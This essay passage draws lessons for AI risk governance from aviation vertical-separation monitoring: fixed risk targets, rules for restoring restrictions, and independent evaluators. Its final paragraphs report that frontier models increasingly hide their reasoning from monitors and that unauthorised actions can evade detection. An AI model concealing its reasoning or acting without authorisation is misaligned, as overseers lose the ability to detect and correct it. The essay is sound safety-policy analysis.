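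The jet's flight plan called for a descent to level 360 at Brasília. Its crew had understood their clearance to mean level 370 all the way to Manaus, and controllers did not correct them. Soon after the jet passed Brasília, its transponder stopped transmitting. Controllers no longer received its height, and the collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft could not detect the conflict. The crew and the controllers then repeatedly tried and failed to reach each other by radio. The jet had been at the wrong level for about an hour when it hit the Boeing. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed a combination of individual and institutional failures in air traffic control.

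Neither altimeter was at fault. Both aircraft held their height precisely and followed the middle of the airway, and this accuracy made the collision more likely. On a route as busy as the RVSM calculation assumes, an aircraft that spends an hour at the wrong level has about a 4 percent chance of a collision if aircraft scatter sideways by 550 metres. The chance rises to more than 25 percent if aircraft use accurate satellite navigation and don't deliberately offset their paths from the centreline.

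The loss of one transponder signal disabled two safeguards. Satellite surveillance over the North Atlantic generally relies on the transponder too. A revised model that multiplied the chance that a controller misses an error by the chance that the collision-avoidance equipment fails would treat the two failures as independent, and could badly understate the risk.

### Revising the model and the target together

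The planning group's mathematicians intend to use a revised model from the 2026 data onwards. It will account for surveillance, describe the surrounding traffic more accurately and reduce the influence of unusually long events. The group noted at its 2025 meeting that the new method might lower the estimates immediately. The 2026 briefing presents a review of the method as the response to the high vertical risk, and ICAO is separately reviewing whether the target is realistic. The region is also addressing the causes through guidance for crews and better coordination between control centres.

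Describing traffic more accurately is a sound way to improve the risk estimate, because an hour at the wrong altitude is less dangerous in empty airspace than on a busy track. Giving long deviations less weight merely because they are unusual would be a mistake, since rare and serious errors produce most of the risk.

But the planners are repeating the problem of 1978 on a larger scale. ICAO describes the target as the basis of every recent reduction in spacing in the region. If the model and the target change in the same period, nobody will be able to tell from the published figures whether flying has become safer. Suppose the old model gives 20 for 2026 and the new one gives 4. A reader who sees only the second figure might conclude that risk had fallen by four-fifths in a year. ICAO could prevent this by publishing both figures for several years and applying the new model to the earlier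 data.

### High estimates in the Pacific and the Americas

The Pacific Approvals Registry and Monitoring Organization (PARMO), the US agency that monitors much of the Pacific, reported a vertical risk of 25.4 per billion flight hours for 2024, five times the target. Equipment error contributed only 0.08 (PARMO, 2025). Aircraft spent 880.5 minutes at incorrect levels, including 240 minutes when one flew unprotected because another aircraft had the same flight identification. Controllers had not acted properly on the system's alerts. The 240-minute event added little to the estimate because there was hardly any traffic nearby, so a model can include long events and still account for quiet airspace.

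Other events led to specific fixes. In one, the control system had dropped an expired flight plan, and an aircraft flew for 100 minutes without a proper handover. Engineers then made the system keep flight plans longer. In another, the system had kept the previous day's plan and controllers missed several warnings, so engineers changed the software and controllers took refresher training.

By 2025 the Pacific estimate had fallen to 8.05, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026). On the busy routes between the North American mainland and Hawaii, it fell from 15.1 to 6.4. Controllers reported 42 deviations there, compared with 40 before, but their total duration halved. ICAO attributes the improvement to corrective action by the control centres. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the estimate depends on few events, but the corrective action could at least make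 flying safer.

The Americas have a similar problem. The vertical risk in US-controlled Caribbean airspace was 12.12 in 2023, with equipment accounting for only 0.07, according to NAARMO's *Vertical Safety Monitoring Report for U.S. Caribbean Airspace* (2024). The largest contribution came from one data-entry error that affected an aircraft for 31 minutes. Across the wider region, five areas of airspace exceeded the target in 2024, up from two in 2023. RASG-PA's *Large Height Deviations in Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM) Airspace* (2026) reports that coordination errors between control centres made up 86 percent of the large height deviations. This regional safety group also warns governments that an estimate below the target is not sufficient if it is rising.

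An authority can also bring an estimate closer to the target by enlarging the area it covers. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) gives a combined risk of 5.67 for the Pacific and Japan, where the risk was 3.21, and a risk of 1.55 for the rest of Asia. Averaging all of this airspace by flight hours would give about 2.6, well below the target, but passengers flying to Hawaii would be no safer. An AI developer could lower its estimate in the same way by averaging the failures of its biology filter over every product it sells.

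### Deciding the response in advance

Bringing back the 2,000-foot minimum would halve the number of available flight levels, and it might not help much, because a coordination error can still put an aircraft at a level that other traffic is using. ICAO's annual reports for the North Atlantic don't give a level of estimated risk at which the old spacing would return. Planners use the target to decide whether they may reduce the spacing, but it doesn't specify what they should do if the risk rises afterwards.

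An AI developer should settle this before it loosens a restriction, while nobody knows whether the result will be good or bad. The rule could be as simple as this illustrative one:

| Estimated risk | Response |
|---|---|
| At or below the target | Keep the looser restriction |
| Up to twice the target | Allow no further loosening and correct the cause within three months |
| More than twice the target in two reviews in a row | Restore the old restriction |
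| More than ten times the target in any review | Restore the old restriction immediately |

This rule, applied to the North Atlantic's vertical estimates, would have stopped further reductions after 2022 and restored the old spacing after 2024. Requiring two bad reviews limits the effect of a single unlucky year. A developer could hold reviews monthly instead of yearly because its logs accumulate quickly.

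The developer should also keep its measurement method fixed while a decision is pending. Suppose it has agreed to restore its old biology filter if auditors find more than 20 dangerous answers in a monthly sample, and they find 30. The developer objects that 15 of these only repeat textbooks and should not count. It may be right, but it was counting such answers when it chose the limit of 20. If they made up half of the total in earlier months, the equivalent limit without them is 10, and the model still fails with 15.

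Freezing the measurement method completely would be unwise if someone discovered that the tests had been missing a serious danger. The developer could therefore immediately adopt any correction that raises the risk estimate. A correction that lowers the estimate would have to wait until after the decision, and outsiders would see the old and new methods applied to the same data before the developer adopted it.

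### Whether a developer can restore a restriction

Canada recently had to reverse part of a change to North Atlantic flight procedures. Crews used to need a separate clearance before entering oceanic airspace. Iceland and Portugal dropped this step in March 2024, and Canada and Norway followed in December. In Canadian airspace, many crews misunderstood the route messages that controllers sent by data link, which led to pilot errors, crowded radio frequencies and extra work for controllers. Several months of outreach to airlines did not solve the problem. With the busiest summer on record approaching, Canada went back to reading certain route changes aloud and told eastbound crews which oceanic level to expect.

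According to ICAO, neither measure was in the safety case for the change. Canada could still respond quickly because its controllers had kept their radios and knew the old procedure. The number of reports in its oceanic airspace returned to normal in the second half of 2025. The United Kingdom had not yet made the change and postponed it until after the summer of 2026. The planning group also revised its template for safety cases to cover changes that perform worse than expected, and added a definition of "success criteria".

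A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore a filter within minutes if it has kept the old filter working with the current model. Restoring human approval is harder, because a company that has dismissed the employees who approved an agent's changes would have to hire and train replacements. A company should therefore keep enough of these employees in practice until it has evidence that the looser arrangement meets the risk target.

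Users' objections can make a reversal difficult even when it is technically easy. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. That dispute was not about a safety restriction, but a hospital or software company that relied on a looser model would have a stronger complaint. A developer can reduce this pressure by describing a new permission as a trial, stating what would end it, and requiring business customers to keep a fallback.

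Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot restore the restriction, because it cannot recall the copies. It can still withhold the next model.

The evidence for an irreversible step should therefore be much stronger. Suppose a developer could detect and reverse an unsafe change to its own service in three months, whereas people would use published weights for five years. A wrong decision about the weights would expose the public to the excess risk for 20 times as long. If the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the reversible change, it should accept only a 0.25 percent chance for the weights, even if the yearly harm is the same. The developer should usually offer the model through its own service first, so that it can study real use before deciding whether to publish the weights.

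Even a quick reversal can't take back the answers a system has already given. If a weaker filter lets through 20 more dangerous answers a month and the developer takes two months to notice, users will already have received 40 extra dangerous answers.

### Who measures the risk

In aviation, reports of deviations are reviewed before the regional monitoring agencies use them to calculate the risk. In the US Caribbean, a group that included controllers and safety analysts reviewed 110 reports for 2023 and confirmed 63 as large height deviations. Over the North Atlantic, one group classifies the events and a separate group of mathematicians calculates the risk.

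The agencies are not fully independent. The FAA controls traffic in the US Caribbean and also runs NAARMO, the agency that monitors it. NAARMO still published a risk estimate more than twice the target. The agencies also depend on honest reporting, and they put some pressure on countries that don't supply data. The agency covering much of Asia proposed listing Afghanistan and Myanmar as deficient for this reason. It also questioned whether six control centres, including Delhi and Hanoi, were missing deviations, because they had several times reported none for a month.

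AI companies have begun to allow outside monitoring, but there is no common measure. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

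These evaluators may learn far more about a model than a monitoring agency learns about an aircraft, but neither company has agreed with them on a maximum level of risk. An evaluator can therefore report that a safeguard is weak, but not that the company has exceeded a target. Because the four assessors have different scopes, outsiders also can't add up any figures they produce or compare them with another company's.

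The White House has secured a broader commitment from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 as part of a voluntary accord from September (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. An audit can establish that a company followed its procedures, but someone still has to measure how often those procedures fail.

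Incident reports could supply some of that information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Like reports of large height deviations, these depend on someone noticing the event and recognising its importance. They would be more useful if developers also reported less serious failures and the number of tasks or conversations in which such failures could have occurred. An agency could then calculate rates, compare companies and question a developer that never reported anything.

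Detection is becoming harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

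A falling number of recorded incidents could therefore mislead. Suppose monitors catch 80 percent of a model's unauthorised actions and record 40 in a month, which means about 50 occurred. With the next model, they catch only 40 percent and record 24 in a month, which means about 60 occurred. Recorded incidents have fallen by 40 percent, although actual incidents have risen by 20 percent. Evaluators would need to remeasure the detection rate for every new model, for instance by having it attempt known violations, and use that rate to correct the incident count before comparing it with the target.
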